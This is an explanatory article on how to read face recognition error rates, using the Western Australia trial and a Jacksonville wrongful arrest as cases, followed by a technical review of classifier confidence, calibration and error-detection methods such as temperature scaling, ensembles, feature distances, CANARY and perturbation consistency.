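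Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* gives the share of scans that produced a false match, 0.00065%, as the false match rate. That rate should be the share of comparisons, and each scan is compared with every image on the list. If the list held 4,000 images, for example, the trial made about 5.5 billion comparisons, and roughly one in 600 million was a false match.

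The share of wrong alerts also depends on who walks past. At the Perth Royal Show, the system scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts, about one for every 15,000 faces, compared with one for every 4,700 over the whole trial. If false alerts were as common per scan at the show as elsewhere, one or two of the 15 would have been wrong, or about 10%. At a football final in Cardiff in 2017, where South Wales Police first used the technology, 2,554 of 2,632 alerts were wrong, or 97%.

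In Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026), Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia argues that the error rate will be clear only when courts have tried the 122 people arrested, and that it would be 50% if half were not convicted. But a court can acquit someone whom the camera identified correctly, so the share of people not convicted doesn't measure how often the camera misidentifies people. Police commissioner Col Blanch said that none of the nine wrong alerts led to an arrest or a complaint, and that officers asked each person questions.

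None of these figures shows how many people on the list walked past without triggering an alert. A stricter threshold would make the published results look better by reducing wrong alerts, but it would also miss more people on the list. Testers can measure these misses by putting volunteers on a test list and having them walk past the cameras.

The trial also relied on a threshold tested elsewhere. The Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) names the algorithm as NEC's NeoFace M40, which the Metropolitan Police also uses. The force's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026) commits it to a threshold in line with British police experience and the National Physical Laboratory's advice. That is a reasonable starting point, but Perth's population differs from London's, and none of the groups in NIST's search test represents Aboriginal Australians. The force plans to monitor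 alerts by ethnicity, but nine wrong alerts are too few to compare groups.

### An "85 percent match" in Jacksonville

In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from someone he met in a grocery store car park and later learned it was stolen. Investigators ran an image from surveillance video through face recognition software, which flagged Jalil Richardson as an 85 percent match, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed he was at work at the time of the sale. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges.

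Biometric Update describes the same figure as "85 percent accuracy". Neither account explains how the software calculated it, so it can't be read as an 85% chance that Richardson was the seller. Even a very rare score can be weak evidence in a large gallery. Suppose only one stranger in a million would score 85 or more against the image. In a database the size of FACESNXT, which the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office can access, about 40 strangers would score that high. If there were an even chance that the seller was enrolled and scored that high too, a candidate drawn at random from those scoring 85 or more would be the seller about 1.2% of the time. The highest-scoring candidate would be more likely to be the seller, but an investigative search without a threshold returns a highest-scoring candidate even when the person sought isn't enrolled.

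The sheriff's office replied that face recognition is one tool among many and that it is "incorrect to assume that facial recognition was the deciding factor" in the arrest. Reason reports that the only other investigative step anyone identified was showing a photo line-up to the witness and his brother. In a lawsuit over another Jacksonville-area arrest, the American Civil Liberties Union explains that a line-up adds little in such cases because the software selects someone who looks like the suspect, and police choose the other photographs to resemble that person. A witness who remembers the real seller is therefore likely to pick the software's candidate, even if that candidate is innocent.

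## What a classifier's own confidence says about its errors

Unlike a matcher's similarity score, a classifier's softmax confidence at least has the form of a probability. It requires no extra computation, because the classifier already produces it when assigning a label. Most of what is known about monitoring classifiers builds on this confidence score.

### Confidence, margin and entropy

In the earlier example, logits of 3, 1 and 0 gave probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the softmax confidence was 0.844. Two other monitors use the same output. The margin is the gap between the two highest logits, here 2. The entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the classes:

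$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

The entropy in this example is 0.52. It would be zero if one class had all the probability, and $\ln 3$, about 1.10, if the three classes were equally likely. High entropy suggests an error, so a monitor uses its negative as the confidence score.

All three measures rank the inputs the same way when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are more, as with these two invented images.

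| Image | Probabilities | Confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.95 |

Images A and B look equally safe by confidence. B looks safer by margin because no other class is close to its top class, while A looks safer by entropy because only two classes are plausible. Which monitor works best depends on whether a classifier's errors come mostly from pairs of similar classes or from images that fit no class well.

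### Wrong predictions tend to get lower confidence

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested whether softmax confidence could detect classifier errors on images, text and speech. Later work has used this method as its baseline.

| Task | Error rate | AUROC | Average confidence of wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
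| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.97 | 86% |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5.0% | 0.93 | 80% |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.7% | 0.87 | 66% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 0.82 | 74% |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 topics | 7.3% | 0.89 | 53% |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 3.7% | 0.96 | 71% |

On CIFAR-10, a reviewer would find errors much faster by starting with the classifier's least confident predictions than by checking at random, though many of those low-confidence predictions would be correct.

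The last column can't show by itself that softmax confidence is misleading at face value, though Hendrycks and Gimpel took it as a sign of that. A perfectly calibrated classifier could produce almost exactly the CIFAR-10 figures. Suppose it gives 98% confidence to 900 images and 70% to another 100. It makes 18 errors in the first group and 30 in the second, so its error rate is 4.8% and its average confidence on those errors is about 80%. Their test of the digit classifier on random noise is more convincing. Its average confidence was 91%, although there was no digit to recognize.

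### Why training produces overconfidence

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compares the confidence of a range of networks with their accuracy to find out whether the confidence is too high. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network of a 1998 design had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9%. A modern 110-layer network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5% because its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

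The loss that training minimizes helps explain this overconfidence. For each training image, the usual loss is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability given to the true class. If the true class is the first one in the example with logits 3, 1 and 0, the loss is 0.17. Doubling the logits to 6, 2 and 0 raises the confidence to 98% and cuts the loss to 0.02, without changing the predicted label. A large network can classify almost every training image correctly, after which training can still lower the loss by making the logits larger. The larger logits also raise the network's confidence in its wrong predictions on new images.

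When Guo and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, its loss on test images got worse late in the run while its error rate improved from 29% to 27%. The network was overfitting its probabilities but not its labels. They also found that calibration worsened with deeper and wider networks, with batch normalization (a technique that stabilizes training) and with less weight decay, which penalizes large weights. They did not claim to have shown that these factors cause poor calibration.

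### Fitting a temperature

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 evens out the probabilities, and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. The engineer leaves the network unchanged and chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest average loss on labelled images not used for training. This takes a fraction of a second because $T$ is the only number to find.

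For example, suppose a two-class classifier always produces a margin of 3. Its confidence is then 95%, but only 85% of its predictions on the held-out images are right. The average loss is 0.50 at $T = 1$ and reaches its minimum of 0.42 at $T = 3/\ln(0.85/0.15)$, or about 1.73. At that temperature the confidence is 85%.

Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with several more flexible methods, such as matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a fitted matrix and adds an offset for each class.

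| Data set | ECE before | After temperature scaling | After matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 200 species | 9.19% | 1.85% | 21.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.60% | 0.83% | 1.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 25.49% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 5.48% | 1.86% | did not converge |
| Newsgroup posts | 8.02% | 4.11% | 9.10% |
| Reuters news stories | 0.85% | 0.91% | 1.58% |

Matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters to fit on CIFAR-100 but had only 5,000 held-out images, so it overfitted and made calibration worse. Temperature scaling worked well because most of the miscalibration was of one simple kind, in which all the logits were too large. It made little difference to the Reuters classifier, which was already well calibrated.

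### Temperature can change which inputs look safest

Temperature scaling never changes the order of the classes for one input, so the predicted label and the accuracy stay the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as preserving the ranking of predictions. But a monitor ranks different inputs against each other, and with more than two classes, temperature scaling can change that ranking, even for just two inputs with four classes. People often assume otherwise. For example, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) states that temperature scaling improves calibration without changing the ranking of softmax confidence.

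| Input | Logits | Confidence at $T=2$ | At $T=1$ | At $T=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, −20, −20 | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| B | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.475 | 0.711 | 0.948 |

A is the more confident prediction at $T = 1$, and B is at $T = 0.5$. To see why, write the confidence in terms of the gap $m_j$ between the top logit and each other logit:

$$p_{\text{top}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j} e^{-m_j/T}}$$

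At a low temperature, the sum depends mostly on the closest rival to the top logit. That rival is 1 below the top for A and 2 below for B, so B has the higher confidence. At a high temperature, all the rivals contribute substantially. B has three and A in effect has one, so A has the higher confidence. The order switches at $T = 1/\ln 3$, about 0.91.

Raising the temperature to fix overconfidence can cause the same switch. If the original logits were twice as large, B would have the higher confidence at $T = 1$ and A at $T = 2$. AUROC and AURC can therefore change after temperature scaling, so an engineer who uses confidence to choose cases for review should measure them again. Platt scaling applied to the confidence itself keeps the order.

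### When confidence rounds to one

Rounding can also damage the ranking. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so very high confidences can all round to exactly 1. In a two-class problem, this happens in the common 32-bit format once the margin passes about 17. Margins of 18 and 30 give the same confidence, although the second prediction may be much less likely to be wrong. The limit is about 8 in 16-bit format and 37 in 64-bit.

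Jaeger and colleagues noticed the problem when they stored logits in 16 bits to save disk space. They then found that even 32 bits were too few for their vision transformers, which were more accurate and more confident than their convolutional networks.

| Classifier and data | AUROC, 16-bit | 32-bit | 64-bit | Outputs with rounding errors at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.6930 | 0.8585 | 0.9490 | 82% |
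| Transformer, BREEDS (ImageNet photographs) | 0.7265 | 0.8888 | 0.9435 | 53% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.9198 | 0.9373 | 0.9373 | 1.5% |

Changing the number format raises the transformer's AUROC on CIFAR-10 by nine points, more than the gain over the softmax baseline reported for many new methods. A published comparison that computed a transformer's softmax in 32 bits may therefore have understated the baseline's performance. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits or applying a temperature before the softmax. Converting the logits is cleaner, since a temperature can reorder the inputs. Another option is to rank inputs by the sum in the formula above, $\sum_j e^{-m_j/T}$, without adding the 1. A small sum means high confidence, and computers can store very small numbers much more precisely than numbers just below 1.

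### Calibration as images degrade

Guo and colleagues assumed that the training images, the held-out images and the images in use all come from the same distribution. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested what happens when the distributions differ. They trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, fitted the temperature on clean images, and then tested the networks on images corrupted in 16 ways at five strengths. They also trained a model to predict clicks on online advertisements and simulated a changing market by replacing some input values with random ones.

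One alternative they tested was the deep ensemble, which averages the probabilities from a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. If three of five networks give class 1 a probability of 95% and the other two give it 5%, the average is 59%, although each network is 95% confident in its own answer. The networks mostly agree on familiar images, so the average stays high. They tend to disagree more on degraded images, which lowers the ensemble's confidence as accuracy falls.

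For each data set, the table gives the median ECE over all shifted versions, followed by the upper quartile, which the worst quarter of versions exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertisement clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127, 0.288 | 0.102, 0.164 | 0.097, 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049, 0.180 | 0.072, 0.129 | 0.113, 0.149 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034, 0.174 | 0.043, 0.109 | 0.085, 0.116 |
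| Ensemble of 10 | 0.037, 0.110 | 0.032, 0.053 | 0.100, 0.141 |

On both sets of photographs, a temperature fitted on clean images still helped, cutting the median calibration error on CIFAR-10 by more than half. But the benefit shrank as the corruption grew, and ensembles did far better on the most corrupted images. On the advertisements, temperature scaling made calibration worse than doing nothing. Ensembles did not improve the ECE there either, although they had the best Brier score for most of the range. Ovadia and colleagues attribute the differences in Brier score mainly to its calibration component, so the two measures of calibration give conflicting results for ensembles on this data.

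Doubling the width of a single network brought no improvement on photographs under medium or strong corruption, so the ensemble's advantage there does not come simply from having more parameters. Most of the gain came with the first five networks, but five networks take about five times as much computation to train and run as one. Averaging also can't help when all the networks make the same mistake with high confidence. In a test on DNA sequences that mixed ten known classes of bacteria with 60 unknown ones, ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right.

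### Newer networks are better calibrated

Ovadia and colleagues used convolutional networks that were standard at the time. Two years later, in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that higher accuracy was largely no longer linked to worse calibration. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which do not rely on convolutions, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated. This held even after temperature scaling had removed the older networks' simple overconfidence. CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and texts and can classify photographs without being trained on the classes, was well calibrated for its accuracy.

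Calibration still worsened as corruption increased, but more slowly in the newer families. Larger networks were slightly worse calibrated on clean images but better calibrated on strongly corrupted ones. More training data did not explain the difference between families. For one convolutional network, the ECE after temperature scaling stayed between 0.018 and 0.019 whether the initial training used 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters most. Their results fit this explanation but don't confirm it, because the families were also trained differently.

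A low ECE on shifted data can also be a coincidence. One family in the study, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was underconfident on clean images, and its calibration improved as corruption increased. Suppose such a classifier is 80% accurate with an average confidence of 70%. If corruption lowers its accuracy to 68% and its confidence to 67%, the gap shrinks from ten points to one, even though confidence fell by only three points while accuracy fell by twelve. With a temperature fitted on clean images, this family's calibration worsened under corruption, as it did for the other families.

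Using many bins inflates the ECE, because each bin then holds few images and its accuracy and confidence differ by chance. The effect is larger for less accurate networks. In one set of networks, the number of bins determined whether the more accurate ones looked better or worse calibrated. Differences of a few thousandths in ECE therefore mean little, and accuracy usually matters more. Minderer and colleagues compared two vision transformers, one with an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, the other with an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 0.010. When they assigned penalties to errors and to refusals, the more accurate network had the lower total penalty in every setting they tried for this pair.

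Softmax confidence has also worked well for ranking errors on clean images. In 201 evaluations, Kalita and Singh compared it with a score based on whether a prediction stays the same after slight rotation, blur and other mild changes to the image. On average, confidence detected errors better in every family of models, including vision transformers. For convolutional networks used without retraining, its AUROC was 0.057 higher, and it needed a small fraction of the computation. It failed when images had been deliberately altered to mislead the classifier. Its AUROC for telling clean images from attacked ones was 0.37, below the 0.5 expected by chance, which means the attacked images tended to get higher confidence than the clean ones.

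### Why old data cannot calibrate for an unseen shift

Temperature scaling fits a classifier's confidence to how often predictions with given logits were right on the old data. In the two-class example, predictions with a margin of 3 were right 85% of the time, and the fitted temperature of 1.73 reproduced that figure. Suppose a new camera blurs the images, so that predictions with a margin of 3 are right only 60% of the time. The system will still report 85% confidence. The correct temperature would now be about 7.4, but that value can't be estimated from the old data.

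A more flexible formula would not solve the problem, because any function of the logits gives the same estimate for every margin of 3, and the old labels set that estimate at 85%. Unlabelled images from the new camera are not enough in general either, because the same images and logits are compatible with an accuracy of 60% or 85%. Consistent with this, Minderer and colleagues found that the best temperature differed between data sets and, for most networks, rose as the images became less like the training data.

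Some shifts do not harm calibration. If a traffic camera records more dusk scenes, but predictions with given logits are right as often as before, a calibration that was accurate at every level of confidence stays accurate. Average confidence falls along with accuracy. Mild corruption may be close to this case, which would explain why the temperature fitted to the original data still helped on many of the degraded photographs in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues.

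A change in class proportions is different, because it can be corrected without new labels as long as each class looks the same as before. The engineer multiplies each probability by the ratio of the new class share to the old one, and rescales the results to add up to one:

$$p^{\text{new}}_c \propto p_c \cdot \frac{\pi^{\text{new}}_c}{\pi^{\text{old}}_c}$$

For the disease test in the first section, the formula converts the 67% chance that a positive result is right in the clinic to 8% in the screening programme. Changing the temperature can't do this, because with two classes it can't lower the confidence in the predicted class below 50%. The new class shares can be estimated from unlabelled data with the kind of repeated re-weighting that Brümmer and Garcia-Romero used for voice scores. Kalita and Singh found this kind of shift between the official training and test parts of OCTMNIST,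 a set of retinal scans. Correcting for it removed about 40% of the gap between the classifier's accuracy and the much higher consistency of its predictions.

When images come from a new camera or hospital, the safest remedy is to label a small sample of them and measure the classifier's accuracy on it. With 200 labelled images and a true accuracy of 60%, the estimate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is easily precise enough to show that a stated confidence of 85% is too high.

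## Signals added to a classifier's confidence

An image classifier computes logits from a feature vector, often several hundred numbers long, and then computes its confidence from the logits. Two photographs can therefore have the same confidence but very different features. If those differences separate right answers from wrong ones, a second signal can detect errors that confidence does not.

Shin and Kim (2026) base their argument in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* on a vision transformer with 768 features. For any given image, confidence rises fastest when the features change in one particular direction, and small changes in any of the 767 directions at right angles to it leave confidence almost the same. This is true of any single number computed from 768 others, so the argument shows only that confidence discards information. Shin and Kim acknowledge that only experiments can show whether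 the discarded information helps to find errors.

Researchers have looked for signals to add to a classifier's confidence by training networks to predict errors, measuring how far an image is from the training images, repeating the prediction with parts of the network switched off, and making small changes to the image or the network's weights.

### Training a network to predict errors

ConfidNet, the add-on network that Corbière and colleagues introduced in 2019, estimates the probability of the true class from the classifier's features. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, its training target is 0.844 if the first class is the true one and 0.114 if the second is. The softmax confidence is 0.844 either way. Training minimizes the squared difference between the score $g(x)$ and the target:

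$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(g(x_i) - p_{y_i}(x_i)\bigr)^2$$

The true class is unknown when the system is in use, so ConfidNet has to estimate its target, the probability the classifier gave to the true class, from the features. The prediction must be correct if the target is above one half, because no other class can then have a higher probability, and wrong if the target is below $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes.

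The formula also implies that ConfidNet can help only where the classifier's probabilities are wrong in a way that can be predicted from the features. The squared loss is lowest when $g(x)$ equals the average target over the possible true classes. If the classifier's probabilities are exactly right, that average is $\sum_c p_c^2$, or 0.727 in the example, which can be computed without a second network. DOCTOR, a published score based on this sum, had an average AUROC of 0.851 on one network in Shin and Kim's tests on shifted images, against 0.854 for softmax confidence. ConfidNet could help if, for example, a classifier gave 95% confidence to every animal photographed on snow but mislabeled a third of them. It could learn to lower the score when the features indicate snow.

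ConfidNet can learn the warning signs of a mistake only from the classifier's errors on the images used to train ConfidNet. A large network labels almost all its own training images correctly, which leaves few errors to learn from unless the engineer sets aside other images. The learned warning signs also fail if a shift in the data brings new kinds of error. For example, if a new scanner adds streaks that lead to confident mistakes, ConfidNet has had no examples that link streaks to errors.

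OpenMix, published by Zhu and colleagues in 2023, changes the training of the classifier itself. It adds an extra class for outliers, meaning images that belong to none of the real classes, and blends outliers with ordinary training images:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\,x_{\text{outlier}}$$

In OpenMix, with $\lambda = 0.7$, the training target for a blend of an ape and an outlier is 70% ape and 30% extra class. In use, the confidence is the largest probability among the real classes. The training is meant to lower this confidence for atypical images that an ordinary network would label confidently, but it works only if the difficult images in use resemble the blends. Kalita and Singh correctly call OpenMix a training method that changes the model, whereas Shin and Kim describe it as an added network like ConfidNet. AUROC alone is not a fair test of OpenMix or of other monitors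 that change the classifier.

### Distance from the training images

Distance signals compare an image's features with stored features from the training set. They can catch a confident error on an image unlike anything the classifier learned from. The nearest-neighbour method returns the distance to the $k$-th closest training image. The Mahalanobis distance, which Lee and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2018, summarizes the training features $f$ by their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

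$$D(x) = (f(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu)$$

The distance $D$ measures each displacement from the mean relative to the usual variation in that direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A displacement of 0.5 adds 0.25 to $D$ in the first feature and 25 in the second. A common version computes the distance to each class's mean and takes the smallest.

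Trust Score, which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2018, also uses the predicted label. It divides the distance to the nearest example of any other class by the distance to the nearest example of the predicted class. If these distances are 6 and 4, the score is 1.5. A score below 1 means the image lies closer to another class than to the predicted one, which suggests an error even if confidence is high.

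All these methods assume that wrong predictions lie further from the relevant training examples than right ones. As with OpenMax, a new camera can break this assumption by moving every image's features. Trust Score is a ratio, so it doesn't change if all distances grow by the same factor. But if the camera moves the features by 10 at right angles to the differences between classes, the distances of 6 and 4 become about 11.7 and 10.8, and the score falls from 1.5 to 1.08 although the prediction is as good as before.

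Shin and Kim tested these signals on ImageNet classifiers under 77 shifts. The table gives the average AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions.

| Monitor | ViT-B/16 (transformer) | ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | EfficientNet-B4 (convolutional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Trust Score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
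| Nearest neighbours | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |

None of the distances beat confidence on average, and on the transformer the Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance. The transformer's result also depended on the shift. Its Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.35 on ImageNet-R, which shows the classes as drawings, sculptures and other renditions, but 0.80 on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects photographed in varied positions and settings. Testing only on ObjectNet would therefore not have revealed the failure on ImageNet-R.

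Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, used only an image's distance from the training images to decide whether to accept the classifier's answer. They measured distance from the ImageNet training set using features from a separate network, DINOv2, and accepted an answer only if enough training images lay within a set distance. To score the method, they averaged the gain in accuracy over coverages from 10% to 100%, then divided it by the average gain that perfect accuracy at every coverage would give. For one vision transformer, the score was 0.45 on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs similar to the originals, and 0.21 on ObjectNet.

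Most of that drop comes from the classifier's lower accuracy. It was right on 70% of the ImageNet-V2 images and 27% of the ObjectNet images, and at those accuracies even a perfect ranking would score about 0.81 and 0.43. Distance therefore achieved about 55% of the possible gain on ImageNet-V2 and 50% on ObjectNet, though the ObjectNet result varied widely between groups of classes. Kazanskii and Kasianov did not compute the same gain for softmax confidence, so it is unclear whether distance would improve on it.

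### CANARY: combining distance with confidence

Shin and Kim suspected that most feature distances add little when combined with confidence because they repeat what confidence already measures. They tested different kinds of distance, each alone and combined with confidence. Measuring distance to the predicted class instead of to the whole training set raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when distance was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with confidence.

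Their method, CANARY, tries to isolate what confidence leaves out. It requires no training, but it does need the classifier's features for its training images. First, it collects the features $\phi(x)$ of all the correctly classified training images and finds the 512 directions in which they vary most. It removes those directions from each feature vector and keeps the remainder, called the residual:

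$$r(x) = (I - VV^{\top})\,(\phi(x) - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average feature vector and the columns of $V$ are the 512 directions. For the transformer with 768 features, variation in 256 directions remains.

For a new image, CANARY measures the distance from the image's residual to the 100th-nearest residual among correctly classified training images of the predicted class. Shin and Kim chose this distance over a Gaussian model because the residuals are nearly normally distributed in some networks but have heavy tails in others.

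Distances and probabilities have different scales, so CANARY converts both to percentiles using clean validation images that the classifier labelled correctly. The distance percentile $s_r$ is the share of those images with a larger distance, and the confidence percentile $s_m$ is found in the same way, with higher values for greater confidence. If a new image lies further out than 98% of the validation images, $s_r$ is 0.02. The final score is

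$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$$

The engineer chooses the weight $w$ that gives the best AUROC on clean labelled images and keeps it fixed when the data change. Three invented images show the effect of $w$.

| Image | $s_m$ (confidence) | $s_r$ (distance) | Score at $w=0.95$ | Score at $w=0.70$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.50 | −1.18 | −1.05 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.02 | −1.28 | −1.97 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.68 | −1.53 |

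By confidence alone, C looks safest and A least safe. At a weight of 0.95, adding the distance changes only the order of A and B, which were close. At 0.70, A also ranks above C.

Shin and Kim tested CANARY on five ImageNet classifiers under 77 shifts each, for a total of 385 conditions. It did at least as well as softmax confidence in 382 of them by excess AURC and in 379 by AUROC. The table gives averages over the 77 shifts, except for the AUROC on clean images.

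| Classifier | AUROC of confidence, clean images | Weight $w$ | AUROC under shift: confidence, CANARY | Excess AURC: confidence, CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.95 | 0.8537, 0.8545 | 0.0582, 0.0578 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.95 | 0.8389, 0.8401 | 0.0823, 0.0813 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.80 | 0.8531, 0.8576 | 0.0614, 0.0569 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.80 | 0.8298, 0.8377 | 0.0742, 0.0666 |
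| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.70 | 0.8318, 0.8406 | 0.0875, 0.0780 |

Many of the gains are tiny. For ViT-B/16, CANARY correctly orders about eight more right-wrong pairs in every 10,000, which no user would notice. The largest gain was for EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet-R, where AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.841. The count of 382 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because 75 of the 77 shifts are 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, applied to the same photographs, so they are far from independent tests. The count does show that CANARY rarely does harm. In the few conditions where it lost, AUROC fell by at most 0.0002. On a larger transformer outside the main test, it fell below confidence in 11 of 77 conditions, by at most 0.0005.

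In the table, the gains are larger for classifiers whose confidence has a lower AUROC on clean images. Shin and Kim call this the headroom law and propose using the clean AUROC to forecast the gain before deployment. They argue that distance helps only by adding information that confidence has not already used, and that less of it remains when confidence ranks errors well. To rule out differences in architecture, they compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed in their final stage of training. The version with the lower clean AUROC, 0.865 against 0.878, gained 0.42 percentage points under shift, while the other gained 0.08. The version that gained more was also slightly more accurate, so lower accuracy doesn't explain its larger gain.

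One pair of networks is limited evidence, since the different training may also have changed what the features contain. The forecast also doesn't fully carry over to other tasks. A small network for CIFAR-100 had almost the same clean AUROC as ResNet-50 but gained more than three times as much. Shin and Kim describe the law as an observed pattern that they have not derived.

Their results also raise doubts about the method's first step, which removes the main feature directions before measuring distance. They argue that this is necessary to avoid repeating what confidence measures, but on Swin-B, where CANARY gained 0.0079 in AUROC, keeping all the directions changed the result by less than 0.001. Removing them still reduces storage, but the gain seems to come from the weighting and from measuring distance to the predicted class. Using the predicted class matters most on ImageNet-A, which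 contains natural photographs selected because they fool classifiers. There, measuring distance to the whole training set instead turned the transformer's small gain into a loss.

CANARY cannot catch an error when the image's residual is typical of the wrong class. If a bear's features fall among those of correctly classified apes, the distance is short and supports the wrong answer. A very large shift could also make distance useless for ranking images. If a new camera pushed every image further out than all the clean validation images, they would all get the same percentile.

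### Repeating the prediction with dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, leaves it on after training. The system can use the average of $T$ runs as its confidence, or measure how much the runs disagree:

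$$I = H\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} p^{(t)}\right) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} H\!\left(p^{(t)}\right)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy from the previous section. Suppose five runs give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. The average is 0.7 and the disagreement is 0.155. If all five runs gave 0.7, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero.

Running a network several times with dropout can catch a confident answer that depends on a few units and changes when they are off. The method relies on the runs disagreeing on images the network gets wrong. But all the runs use the same trained weights, so if the network has learned to associate snow with wolves, most runs will label a husky on snow as a wolf. Kalita and Singh tried an alternative that needs less computation but has even less variety, in which five final layers share one set of features. Averaging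 the layers' outputs raised the AUROC for finding errors only from 0.851 to 0.854.

### Changing the input

A perturbation method makes small changes to the image that should not affect the right answer. Kalita and Singh used six, including a two-degree rotation, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score, which is meant to identify fragile predictions, averages the share of altered copies that keep the original label and one minus the average change in confidence. If five of the six copies keep the label and confidence changes by 0.06 on average, the score is 0.89.

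As the previous section reported, softmax confidence found errors better than this score on clean images. Kalita and Singh's explanation starts from the margin $\gamma$ between the two highest logits. If $\Delta$ is the vector of changes that an alteration makes to the logits, the label can change only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert$$

For example, suppose blur lowers the top logit by 1 and raises the second by 1, so the right-hand side is 2. An image with a margin of 3 keeps its label, while one with a margin of 1.5 may not. Whether the label changes depends on the margin, which the classifier has already computed, and on how much the logits change. Altered copies add information only if the logits of right and wrong predictions tend to change differently when they start out the same.

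Kalita and Singh grouped clean images by margin and tested whether the size of the change separated right from wrong predictions within each group. The average AUROC was 0.515, barely better than chance. The extra copies also slowed the system by a factor of 8 to 15.

Perturbation did help on images with added noise, which made the classifiers badly overconfident. On four kinds of noise, the consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 above the margin's. Blur was the most useful alteration. Used alone, it had an AUROC of 0.878, against 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a label that changes afterwards probably depended on it.

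This is of limited use to an operator who doesn't know what shift to expect. Kalita and Singh compared a predictor trained on confidence and consistency with one that used confidence alone. On noisy images, the gain in AUROC depended on the labelled data available for training.

| Training data for the combined predictor | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | 0.13 |
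| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
| Clean images only | 0.009 |
| Other corruptions, but no noise | 0.002 |

For blurred images, a predictor trained only on other types of corruption did worse with the consistency features than without them, by 0.046.

Deliberate attacks are the other exception. Softmax confidence failed on them, but the consistency score separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83 under the weakest attack. An attacker who knows about the score can try to make the wrong label stable too. In one such test, the score's AUROC fell to 0.09, so attacked images looked safer than clean ones. But only 6% of these attacks changed the label, compared with 98% when the attacker ignored the score. Kalita and Singh tried only one attack of this type, and a better one might both change the label and evade the score.

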